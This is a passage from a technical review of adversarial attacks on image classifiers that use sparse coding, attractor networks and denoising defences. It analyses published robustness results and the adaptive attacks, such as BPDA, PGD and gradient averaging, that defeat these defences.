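Matching the networks' confidence on ordinary test pictures reduces this problem, but it doesn't control how confidence grows on attacked ones. Paiton and colleagues say they did not assess the effect on the decision boundary, and cite other studies for evidence about it. These include the two by Kim and colleagues, whose attacks ignored the sparse code.

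### A front end that keeps only signs

An active LCA coefficient moves as soon as the picture does, and this gives the attacker a way through. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, tried to close it by discarding the coefficients' exact values. One of them, Upamanyu Madhow, had also worked on the theory of Marzi and colleagues, in which a front end keeps only the largest coefficients. The new front end processes a CIFAR-10 picture in five steps:

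1. It cuts the picture into 225 overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each with 48 colour values.
2. It multiplies each patch by each of 500 atoms, which a sparse coding program has learned from clean pictures.
3. For each patch, it keeps the T coefficients with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This is a k-winners-take-all rule.
4. It sets any surviving coefficient to zero if its absolute value is below 3ε‖d‖₁, where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the atom's absolute entries. It replaces every other survivor by its sign times ‖d‖₁.
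5. A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns the result into an array of the original size, and a standard classifier labels it.

The decoder and the classifier are trained together on clean, labelled images. The decoder is trained to improve classification, so it doesn't have to reproduce the image. For a new image, the front end computes each match only once, and the top-T rule replaces the inhibition in an LCA.

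The threshold in step 4 is based on the most an attacker can change one coefficient, which is ε‖d‖₁. An atom of length 1 whose 48 values have equal magnitude has ‖d‖₁ = √48, or about 6.9. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can move its coefficient by at most 0.22, and the threshold is 0.65. If the coefficient is 1.0 and stays among the largest T, the output is 6.9 whatever the attacker does. The attacker can't reverse the output's sign either, because that would take a move of at least 1.3.

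An attacker can, however, push coefficients with absolute values between about 0.43 and 0.87 across the threshold. This makes the output jump between 0 and 6.9, much as it does at a threshold in the front end that rounds pixel values. An attacker can also change which coefficients are among the largest T. With T = 15, the code of a picture can have up to 3,375 nonzero entries, so there may be many coefficients to switch.

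### The adaptive attack and its results

The signs have no useful gradient, so Bakiskan and colleagues attacked the system with BPDA, replacing the jump in step 4 with a smooth curve when computing gradients. Using the identity function instead gave a weaker attack. For step 3, they let the gradient pass through the 30 largest coefficients instead of 15, so that the attack could account for those just below the cut-off. Each attack ran for 40 steps from each of 100 random starting points.

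They compared the front end with two adversarially trained networks that used the same small classifier, a ResNet-32. One used standard adversarial training, and the other used TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack. The l1 norm in the last column is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Defence | No attack | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
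|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Sparse front end, T = 15 | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The front end lost less accuracy on clean images than adversarial training did, and it was trained without adversarial images. It was 6 to 8 points less accurate than adversarial training under the l-infinity attack, even though its thresholds were set for that attack. It was at least 8 points more accurate under the l2 attack and at least 26 points more accurate under the l1 attack.

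Part of the advantage under l2 and l1 comes from the choice of baselines. Both adversarially trained networks were trained only on l-infinity attacks, and Bakiskan and colleagues note that training against one norm works less well against others. A network trained on l2 attacks would have been a stronger baseline for the l2 comparison. The l-infinity comparison also used a modest version of adversarial training, which scored 43.27%, far below the 71.07% that Salvatore and colleagues found for another adversarially trained network.

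### Had the attack finished?

Bakiskan and colleagues followed many of the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues and published the results of varying the attack. These are the results for T = 15 under the l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Steps | Random starts | Coefficients that pass the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, half-size | 1 | 15 | 57.13% |
| 40 | 10 | 15 | 46.89% |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 44.55% |
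| 40 | 100 | 15 | 38.43% |
| 40 | 100 | 30 | 37.33% |

Going from 10 starts to 100 lowered accuracy by another seven or eight points. A drop that large is a warning sign that the search is unfinished. If the next tenfold increase lowered accuracy by as much again, it would be about 30%. That is only an extrapolation, but nothing in the results suggests that 100 starts were enough.

The single long run took 1,000 steps, compared with 400 in total for the ten short runs in the next row, yet it left accuracy ten points higher. It also used smaller steps, so we can't separate the effects of step count, step size and number of starts. Still, a single search seems to get stuck, and a fresh start seems to help more than further steps. We would expect this if the stand-in gradient is only a rough guide to which coefficients will switch. Different starting points would then lead to different switches,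 and with enough of them, one would happen to change the label.

The best attack also depended on T. Passing the gradient through more coefficients strengthened the attack at T = 15 but weakened it at T = 20, where accuracy after 100 starts was 32.63% without this change and 37.25% with it. Under the strongest attack for each of the six values of T tested, accuracy ranged from 32.63% to 37.48%, with no clear trend. The differences between settings may therefore be due as much to the attacks as to the front end.

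Two other checks were more favourable to the defence. Accuracy fell to zero at large budgets, as it should if the attack works. Averaging the gradient over 40 nearby points lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although that test used only 20 steps and one start.

The front end did best against attacks that don't use the model's gradients, but those results probably overstate its robustness. The Boundary Attack needed perturbations with an average l2 length of 3.04 against the front end and 0.88 against the adversarially trained network. But the white-box attack fooled the system on more than half of the pictures it had labelled correctly, using perturbations within the l-infinity budget of 8/255, which have an l2 length of at most 1.74. Much smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack's average therefore exist for most of those pictures. HopSkipJumpAttack, which also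 uses only the final label, gave averages of 3.43 for the front end and 2.08 for the same adversarially trained network. The second figure is more than twice the Boundary Attack's 0.88, so these averages evidently depend heavily on how well the attack searches.

A third attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. It succeeded on all 100 test pictures against every other network, but on only 7% against the front end. A change to a single pixel rarely moves a coefficient across its threshold, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. Bakiskan and colleagues accept that this makes ZOO unsuitable and that its low success rate doesn't show that the defence is secure.

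The tests support a real but uncertain gain over no defence, with accuracy of at most 37.33% under the l-infinity budget. The front end leads by about eight points under l2, but adding random starts to the l-infinity test had at least as large an effect, so a better attack could erase that lead. The lead under l1 is much larger. But by the formula that Bakiskan and colleagues give, each step of their l1 attack changes every pixel value in proportion to its gradient. To a first approximation, an attack with an l1 budget does the most damage by changing only the few values with the steepest gradients. A sparser attack might therefore lower the front end's 47.13% accuracy, and perhaps the other networks' accuracy too.

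### LCANets under a white-box attack

In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) kept the LCA and its exact coefficients but made it the first layer of a convolutional classifier, called an LCANet. The later layers work directly on the sparse code, so the network doesn't need to reconstruct the image.

In slides for a talk on this work, Teti criticised earlier tests for using attacks with little or no knowledge of the sparse coding layer and for making few comparisons with other robust methods. The first criticism applies to the studies by Kim and colleagues. It applies less well to the work of Paiton and colleagues, which Teti also cites, because their attack followed the gradient of the network, including its LCA layer. That network was fully connected, however, and Teti and colleagues describe their attacks as the first with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional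 network.

They compared LCANets with standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks whose first layer was a hand-built model of the primary visual cortex, the brain area on which sparse coding was originally modelled. LCANets were about as accurate as standard networks on clean data and significantly more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur and similar damage.

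The attacks used video clips of human actions from UCF-101. LCANets were competitive with the other networks under the black-box attack, which estimated gradients from a network's responses to many slightly altered inputs. They were not robust to PGD with full access to the network. Teti and colleagues concluded that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, "sparse coding layers are not very robust to white-box attacks".

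In these two results, the attack with less information clearly missed perturbations that existed all along. PGD could find them because an LCA doesn't hide its gradient the way the sign-only front end does. Small changes in the image change an active unit's output, and the attack can trace these changes back through the network's recurrent steps.

This need not contradict Paiton and colleagues. A sparse code may increase the perturbation an attack needs and still leave it within the usual limit on perturbation size. The advantage they found shrank with deeper classifiers and more complicated images, and a 50-layer network that recognises actions in video differs in both respects from a two-layer network that classifies digits.

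The same problem appeared with sound. In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise three spoken words. PGD with a budget of 0.01 reduced accuracy to 2.8% for an LCANet, 38.2% for an ordinary network and 58.8% for a new version with several LCA layers. An attack with the same budget, transferred from a substitute model, had left the LCANet's accuracy unchanged at 93.9%. The PGD results may overstate the new version's robustness. Tripling the budget lowered its accuracy under PGD only to 56.7%, while the one-step attack lowered it to 41.4%, which suggests that PGD had not found the worst perturbations.

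### Combining an LCA layer with adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues predicted that sparse coding could be added to defences that change how a network learns, but they did not test this. Teti and colleagues did, on CIFAR-10 with networks of 18 and 50 layers. They found that adding an LCA layer made adversarially trained networks significantly more robust to both corruptions and attacks.

The two methods may complement each other. The LCA's active coefficients still change under attack, and adversarial training trains the later layers to respond less to those changes. If so, the sparse code is useful alongside adversarial training but cannot replace it.

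A stronger attack might reduce this gain too, but there is some reason to trust the gain more than the results for the sign-only front end. PGD defeated an LCANet without adversarial training, so the LCA layer alone does not block gradient attacks. A gain that survives PGD is therefore less likely to come from masked gradients, though adversarially trained networks still need to be checked for them separately.

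### Robustness to noise in later work

Researchers often describe sparse coding as robust without separating random damage from deliberate attack. In *WARP-LCA*, for example, Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024) call recent convolutional LCA methods highly effective for making image recognition more robust. The LCANets results support this claim for corrupted images, but not for white-box attacks on a network that relies on the LCA alone.

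In the more recent *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn the penalty weight λ together with the rest of the network. They tested robustness only against random noise. On CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise, an ordinary 18-layer network was 44.43% accurate, and one with sparse coding in every convolutional layer was 53.98% accurate. Adjusting λ after training, using 100 unlabelled noisy pictures, raised the sparse coding network's accuracy to 68.34%.

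The adjusted λ grew with the strength of the noise, so the network encoded noisier pictures more sparsely. This works when the noise stays the same after the adjustment, but an attacker can wait until λ is fixed and then compute a perturbation for that value. Dibbo and colleagues describe a similar limit in earlier networks with sparse coding layers, which resisted white-box attacks only if the defender knew the exact attack beforehand.

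## Attractor networks under attack

An attractor network, unlike a sparse code, can remove a perturbation completely, but only if the perturbed image stays in the correct basin of attraction. Testing such a network therefore requires searching for the nearest edges of its basins.

### Dense associative memory

In Hopfield's original network, the memories interfere with one another, and the basins shrink as more memories are added. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield proposed dense associative memory, which reduces this interference by changing the energy to

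E(x) = −Σ F(ξ·x) (the sum runs over the memories ξ),

where F(z) is zⁿ for positive z and 0 otherwise. The product ξ·x measures how well the state x matches a memory. In the original network, the power n was in effect 2.

Suppose a picture matches one memory at 0.6, a second at 0.5 and a hundred others at 0.1 each, where 1 is a perfect match. With n = 2, the first contributes 0.36, the second 0.25 and the other hundred 1.00 combined, so the best match supplies only 22% of the total. With n = 30, it supplies more than 99%, because 0.6³⁰ is 237 times as large as 0.5³⁰ and the other terms are negligible.

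Changing the power changes what the network learns. At a low power, many memories contribute to each decision, so a memory can represent a feature that several digits share, such as a stroke. At a high power, the nearest memory almost entirely determines the decision, and most memories become prototypes that resemble whole digits.

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained such networks on MNIST with powers of 2, 3, 20 and 30. Each had 2,000 learned memories and misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of clean test digits. To classify a digit, the network compares its energy when each class unit is on and when it is off, and updates the class units once instead of running until it settles. As *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) explains, this one-step version is equivalent to a feedforward network with one hidden layer, so its gradient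 is easy to compute. Any robustness it has comes from the shape of the energy, not from repeated correction.

### Images on the decision boundary

Krotov and Hopfield altered each test digit along the gradient towards the network's second-ranked label until that label exactly tied with the first. With powers of 2 and 3, the tied image looked like the original digit with some speckle. With a power of 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint "ghost" of the other digit over it.

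They then moved each image one step past the boundary and tested the other networks on it. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images made on the networks with n = 2 and n = 3. Images made on the n = 30 network fooled the low-power ones, but Krotov and Hopfield consider this harmless because the images resemble both digits. That seems fair for the blends, but a person might still read a digit with a faint ghost over it as the original digit.

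The 97% figure is for transferred attacks, and these were especially weak because the images lie only just past the first network's boundary. About 99% of the images made on each network fooled that same network, including the one with n = 30. The method guarantees this because it searches until the label changes. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) likewise reports that, in this work, high-power networks resist images made on low-power ones but not images made on themselves.

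The comparison therefore depends on how far the search had to move from the original image. The blended images suggest that it had to move further at n = 30, but Krotov and Hopfield set no perturbation budget and reported no distances. They showed three examples for each network and judged them by eye, so we can't tell what share of digits the n = 30 network would get right under an l-infinity budget of 0.3, a common one for MNIST.

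A second experiment started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network classified the result confidently. This produced meaningless speckle with the low-power networks and recognisable digits with the high-power ones. The n = 20 and n = 30 networks classified the speckle with an average confidence of about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. This is useful for rejecting nonsense images, but the experiment did not test attacks that start from a real digit.

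Krotov and Hopfield also replaced the ReLU in ordinary networks with higher powers. This helped, but less than the full model did. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* therefore warns against extending the result to other networks just because they use high powers.

### How far away is the edge?

*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) derives a formula for the perturbation that a dense network can tolerate. A teacher network holds a single pattern of N entries, each +1 or −1, and generates M noisy examples of it. A student network stores the examples and tries to recover the pattern, which is not among them. A typical example has almost no overlap with the pattern, so recovery depends on combining weak evidence from many examples.

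The attacker starts the student at the correct pattern but replaces a share ε of its entries with those of one stored example. (This ε is a share of entries, not a limit on the change to each pixel.) In the case they simulated, the student's energy has a power of 4, and two pulls compete. The pull back to the pattern is proportional to α(1 − ε)³, and the pull towards the example is proportional to ε³. Here α = 6M/N² is the scaled number of examples, and the teacher's noise is set so that another constant equals 1. The student recovers the pattern as long as the first pull is stronger, that is, for ε below

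ε* = α^(1/3) / (α^(1/3) + 1).

At α = 1 the limit is 1/2, and at α = 8 it is 2/3. With the 1,024 entries used in the simulations, these values of α correspond to about 175,000 and 1.4 million examples. About half of the replaced entries already had their new sign by chance, so attacks at the limit flip about 25% and 33% of the entries. The simulations agreed well with the formula.

A random perturbation of the same size favours no particular example, so the competing pull is close to zero and the student recovers, as in the coin-toss argument. More examples help the defender because they all support the pattern, while the attacker uses only one.

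The formula holds for this attack, in the limit of large networks and without noise in the student. An attacker who combined several examples might need fewer changes, so ε* is not a certified radius. Thériault and Tantari also use the model to explain why prototypes are robust. If every example closely resembles the pattern, a student that converges to the wrong example is still close to the right answer.

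*Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (Gaikwad, 2026) measured basins in smaller networks that store random patterns with a power of 3. With 0.005N² memories, recall failed about half the time when 40% of the starting entries, chosen at random, were wrong. With four times as many memories, 35% was enough to cause the same failure rate. An attacker who knows two of the stored patterns can reach the ridge between them with fewer changes. Two random patterns differ in about half their entries, so the attacker needs to flip only half of those, or about 25% of the total.

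Gaikwad also tested an adversary that flipped a fixed share of the correct entries before each of ten rounds of updates, in a network of 500 units with 1,250 memories. The network always recovered when the share was 12% or less, and never at 19% or more. Flipping the most vulnerable entries first worked no better than choosing at random among the vulnerable ones, and Gaikwad concludes that the edge of the basin matters more than the adversary's strategy. But neither adversary aimed at a rival memory, which is what makes Thériault and Tantari's attack so efficient.

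### Memories that resemble one another

The 25% figure applies to patterns at right angles, which agree in half their entries. If two patterns have an overlap of q (the share of entries that agree minus the share that differ), changing (1 − q)/4 of the entries is enough to reach the ridge. For an overlap of 0.8, that is 5%.

It would therefore help if a network formed memories at right angles to one another. Spisak and Friston (2026), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, argue that some do. In their model, learning balances accurate prediction against complexity, which favours attractors that are nearly at right angles. They also argue that such attractors generalise better and carry more information about the causes of the input. Switching the network from one memory to another would also be harder, but this is inferred from the geometry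 rather than tested by attacking their networks.

Gaikwad's experiments show how much recall can suffer when stored patterns are similar. Starting with 20% of the entries wrong, a 500-unit network recalled random patterns every time, even with 12,500 stored. When a third of the patterns shared some entries with the first one, success fell from 98% with 500 patterns to zero with 2,500. Recall was even worse for photographs, which Gaikwad tested by converting CIFAR-10 pictures to 1,024 black or white pixels and storing 200 of them, whose largest overlap was about 0.8. With 10% of the pixels wrong, the network recalled the right picture only 17% of the time.

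Recall on MNIST was perfect in every test, even with 1,000 digits stored and 45% of the pixels wrong, but this was because the conversion made nearly all the digits the same, with an average overlap of 0.998. Recall counted as successful if 95% of the pixels matched, so retrieving the wrong digit would usually have counted too.

All these distances are measured from a stored memory. A new photograph may already lie near the edge of its basin, so even a network with wide basins can misclassify it after a small change.

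### Recent systems and the attacks they faced

In *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) built a classifier from a continuous version of the Hopfield network in which the units have firing rates. The image of a digit sets the starting state, and training shapes the basins so that the network settles at one of ten attractors, which are chosen in advance to represent the ten classes. In a second version, the dynamics include noise that fades as the state nears an attractor. On clean MNIST digits, the first version was 97.2% accurate and the second up to 98.0%.

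The second version also held up better under what they call random adversarial attacks. One replaces a share of the pixels with random values, and the other adds uniform noise to every pixel. Neither uses information about the classifier, so these are tests of random noise, not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense.

*Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2026) extends the restricted Hopfield network, which adds hidden layers to the original design. Lin and colleagues cite their own 2025 tests as showing that the restricted network strongly resists attack. The new version encodes a picture with convolutional layers, reduces the code to plus and minus signs, and then runs the Hopfield network on it. It memorised between 50 and 500 photographs and was scored on its error in reconstructing them, not on classification.

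The tests covered random noise, hidden columns of pixels, changes in brightness and contrast, and attacks transferred from a separate autoencoder. The transferred attacks had a large budget, 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 100 photographs stored, the average squared error under transferred PGD was 0.0064, compared with 0.1254 for a modern Hopfield network, a related design that recalls a weighted average of its memories. Removing the Hopfield part made reconstruction worse under heavy noise when the system had stored 500 photographs, but made no difference with 50. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the removal test under attack, so the encoder may account for much of the resistance.

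They also prove that, with suitable weights, a step of recall never increases the distance between two states. A perturbation therefore cannot grow during that step, but the memories cannot have separate basins either. Suppose A and B are two memories that the step leaves unchanged, and P lies on the straight line between them. Any movement would take P further from A or from B, so the step must leave P where it is. The same holds for every blend of two memories, so the network corrects none of them. To pull blends back to one memory or the other, a network has to push some neighbouring states apart. In this system the reduction to signs can do that, since a tiny change can turn a +1 into a −1, but the proof leaves that step out.

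Shin, Yun and Bae (2026), in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, defend a classifier whose weights have leaked. They freeze the classifier and insert a small module after its first layer, which changes the features x₀ from that layer according to the differential equation

dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx) − cx + G(x₀).

Here σ is the ReLU, W is a learned set of weights, c = 0.12 makes the state decay, and G is a small learned layer. Shin and colleagues chose these Hopfield-type dynamics to pull corrupted features towards stable states. But the right-hand side is the downhill direction of a convex energy,

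½‖σ(Wx)‖² + ½c‖x‖² − G(x₀)·x,

which has a single lowest point for each input. As in a single LCA layer, there are no rival basins, and a change in the picture moves the resting point. The protection more likely comes from the module's training, which uses adversarial images made on the leaked classifier.

The first tests used images from that same source. With the module, a VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 90.4% on clean images, 84.8% under standard attacks transferred from the leaked copy, and 80.0% under attacks designed to transfer well. Retraining the whole classifier on adversarial images gave at most 76.9%, 75.6% and 74.6%, respectively. But the images used for retraining came from attacks on the classifier as it changed during training, so only the module had been trained on the attacks used in the test. Shin and colleagues say only that the attack budget was their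 software's default.

In later tests the module leaked too, and the defenders reset and retrained it after each leak. The attacker could store up to 30 leaked versions and average their gradients. Accuracy remained stable if the defenders trained the module on such averaged attacks. This is a demanding transfer test, but the attacker always worked from old versions. Shin and colleagues argue that a defender who retrains quickly enough never faces an attack computed from the current version.

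Alipour and SeyyedSalehi (2024), in *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples*, did attack the system itself. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct MNIST digits and classify them from its compressed code. They also penalised the output for changing much when the input changed, so that training digits would become attractors when the output was fed back in. Under the one-step gradient attack with a budget of 20/255, accuracy fell from 88.73% to 87.13%. Without the penalty, it fell from 98.17% to 27.84%.

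The system had lost almost ten points of accuracy on clean digits, partly because the penalty took so much computation that training used only 1,000 digits instead of 50,000. The attack was also the weakest available. Alipour and SeyyedSalehi did not try PGD, and they do not say whether the gradient accounted for the feedback loop.

One of Alipour and SeyyedSalehi's illustrations suggests that the attack was failing. They perturbed a training digit with the one-step attack at a budget of 255/255, and the network restored the original. They present this as evidence of a strong attractor, but a budget that large lets an attacker replace the image with a perfect example of another digit. By the checks of Carlini and colleagues, the result is therefore a reason to distrust the attack.

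### Attacking the full dynamics

Very few attractor systems have been tested with a proper adaptive attack. Only two of these five were attacked using gradients computed on the system itself: Krotov and Hopfield's classifier, which makes a single update, and Alipour and SeyyedSalehi's, which was tested with a single attack step. None of the five was tested with an iterative attack that had a stated budget and used gradients computed through the network's updates until it settled. PGD with full access to the model defeated LCANets, which also settle through recurrent steps.

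Lin and colleagues say they used a separate autoencoder because direct gradient attacks are less stable on recurrent, energy-based models. This instability makes the models harder to test in practice, but an attacker has several ways to get around it.

The most direct method is to unroll the updates. If f is one update and the network makes T of them, the final state is f applied T times to the image, and its gradient is the product of T derivatives. Programs that train recurrent networks already perform this calculation.

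A network with a single unit and the update f(x) = tanh(2x) has attractors near +0.96 and −0.96, and a ridge at 0. In this example, the positive attractor stands for the correct label and the picture starts the unit at 0.3. The derivative of the final state with respect to the start is 1.42 after one update, 0.011 after five and 0.0000014 after ten. The derivative becomes tiny but keeps the correct sign, and PGD for an l-infinity budget uses only the sign. Four steps of 0.1 move the start from 0.3 to −0.1, and the unit then settles near −0.96.

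Networks with many units are harder to attack. After many updates, what remains of the gradient mostly reflects the direction in which differences fade most slowly, which may not lead to the nearest edge of the basin of attraction. The attacker can instead compute the gradient after only a few updates, or use a loss that compares how well the early state matches the right memory and a rival. The attacker then tests each candidate image on the complete network. If the units switch between +1 and −1, the attacker can use BPDA to replace the switch with a smooth function when computing gradients. If the dynamics contain noise, as in Chicchi and colleagues' second version, the attacker can use EOT to average the gradient over it.

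A second method suits networks in which the picture u remains as a constant input. The resting state x* then satisfies x* = f(x*, u), and differentiating both sides gives

dx*/du = (I − A)⁻¹B,

where A is the derivative of f with respect to the state, B is its derivative with respect to the picture, and I is the identity matrix. The attacker needs only the resting state and no record of the steps that led to it. If the picture merely sets the starting state, however, B is zero, and so is the gradient everywhere inside a basin. A tester who used this formula on such a network would find it perfectly robust at any budget, which would be pure gradient masking.

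Once the picture has crossed the ridge between two attractors, the network moves it the rest of the way to the wrong one, as it did with the eight-element patterns. The single unit moves from −0.1 to −0.96, the same value a clean picture of the wrong class would reach, so later layers receive no trace of the perturbation.

A defender could still compare the resting state with the original picture. Alipour and SeyyedSalehi do this to screen out pictures that are not digits, rejecting any input whose correlation with its reconstruction is below 0.8. The same check might catch a 3 that has settled as an 8, but an adaptive attacker would add the correlation to the loss and look for a perturbation that passes the check.

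## Published defences re-tested by other researchers

Other researchers have re-tested several sparse and denoising defences, mostly using the defenders' released code, but most attractor networks have not yet been independently tested. Tramèr and colleagues also contacted the defenders before submitting their paper. Every group acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

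### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in an ordinary network with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust networks, k was 10% of the layer's units. They wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that the examples would still exist but an attacker who follows the gradient would not find them.

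The rule hides the gradient because a small change in the picture can replace one winner with another. Suppose two units have outputs of 0.50 and 0.49, only one can win, and the next layer weights them +1 and −1. The next layer receives 0.50. If a perturbation raises the second unit to 0.51, that unit wins and the next layer receives −0.51. A ReLU would have passed both outputs, and their weighted sum would have moved only from 0.01 to −0.01. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the picture, treated as a vector, almost certainly changes the set of winners. Each change can cause others in later layers. The researchers therefore expected BPDA to fail too, because the errors of its smooth approximation would build up from layer to layer.

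They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 0.031. Under the most damaging of five attacks, accuracy was 0% with ReLUs and 13.1% with k-winners-take-all. With adversarial training, it was 43.6% and 50.7%. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the last figure as 50.0%.)

The results passed one of the usual checks for gradient masking, since transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones. Tramèr and colleagues did not find this reassuring, because transferred attacks typically succeed on fewer than half of the images and so can rarely refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the transferred attack weak, and points out that Xiao and colleagues did not consider an attacker who has the training data and can query the network. Xiao and colleagues had also run their white-box attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarting them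 from new points.

When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They plotted the loss along a random direction and found roughly flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient gives the slope of a single plateau and contains no information about the jumps.

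Their final attack therefore estimated the average slope over a wider region. At each of 100 steps, it sampled 20,000 random points around the current picture, with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value. Accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

This result is also relevant to the sign-only front end of Bakiskan and colleagues, which applies a k-winners-take-all rule to each patch. In their own check, they averaged the gradient over only 40 nearby points. A front end that applies the rule once should need fewer points than a network that applies it in every layer, but 40 is still far fewer than 20,000.

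### Stochastic activation pruning and the sparse Fourier transform

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes a network's activity sparse by randomly switching off some units in each layer for every new picture. The probability of switching off a unit depends on the size of its output, and the method scales up the remaining units to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. The attack computed its gradient from one random draw of units, but the network drew a different set when it classified the attacked picture.

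Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of their attack. They also had to correct a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers close to zero, which produced enormous gradients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% with 0.031. They then used a criterion more favourable to the defence, counting an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled the picture ten times out of ten. Accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10%.

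The robust sparse Fourier transform, proposed by Bafna and colleagues in 2018, preprocesses images to defend against attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The number of changed pixels is known as the l0 norm. The defence expresses the image as a sum of cosine waves, keeps the largest coefficients and rebuilds the image from them, repeating the process several times. A change to one pixel spreads over all the waves. In a 784-pixel image of a digit, changing one pixel by 1 changes a typical coefficient by only about 1/28 (0.036), so discarding the smaller coefficients removes most of the change.

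Bafna and colleagues reported more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this figure before running an attack, because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to change how people label a digit. The original test had used adversarial images made for the classifier without the defence.

The front end contains no step that blocks the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote it in software that computes gradients automatically and ran a standard l0 attack on the front end and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for an undefended network, so the front end added no measurable robustness.

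### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detection with cleaning, using autoencoders trained only on clean pictures. Its detectors reject a picture if an autoencoder reconstructs it badly, or if the classifier's output changes too much when the reconstruction replaces the original picture. If the picture passes, another autoencoder, the reformer, reconstructs it for the classifier. The detectors should catch large perturbations, and the reformer should remove small ones.

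Meng and Chen tested MagNet on MNIST against ten attacks that did not take the defence into account. Under nine of them, it classified more than 99% of the attacked digits correctly. They also reported that its accuracy fell to zero when the Carlini-Wagner attack included the reformer. They considered full white-box security unattainable and proposed a weaker threat model, in which the attacker knows the classifier and that MagNet is in use, but doesn't have the autoencoders' weights. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each picture, which raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 80%.

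Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted this threat model and still defeated the defence. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for a perturbation that worked on all of them. The search minimised a sum of three terms:

- the squared length of the perturbation;
- a penalty for each reformer after which the classifier did not yet give the attacker's chosen label;
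- a penalty for each detector that would have raised an alarm.

They also set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean pictures, ten times the defender's rate, which left a safety margin. The resulting pictures fooled the defender's system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

The attacker built this attack on copies of the defence instead of on the undefended classifier, then transferred it. The comparison with a cipher fails because a message encrypted with one key can't be read with another, whereas autoencoders trained on the same task share most of their weaknesses. The same objection applies to the later proposal by Mahfuz and colleagues to choose among several defences at random.

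### The guided denoiser and pixel deflection

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, began with an ordinary denoiser trained to restore pixel values. On ImageNet pictures attacked with a budget of 16/255, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, removing more than 60% of the perturbation, yet accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error grew from layer to layer in the classifier, and by the top layer it was almost as large as it was without denoising.

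They therefore trained the denoiser on the classifier's responses. If x is the clean picture, x̂ the denoised one and f the output of one of the classifier's top layers, the new objective was to minimise

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁.

Accuracy under the same attacks rose to 69.2%, and to 75.2% when perturbations were limited to 4/255. Accuracy on clean pictures was 76.2%. The denoised pictures contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added a helpful one of its own.

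They called some of their attacks white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that the proper word was "oblivious", since the attacks ignored the denoiser. A version of the defence also won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where the organisers tested every entry against 156 attacks submitted by participants. The designers of those attacks probably did not have this denoiser to work with.

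Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD on the released denoiser and classifier as one network. The attack needed no modification because the denoiser is a neural network with a usable gradient. With a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier give every picture any chosen wrong label.

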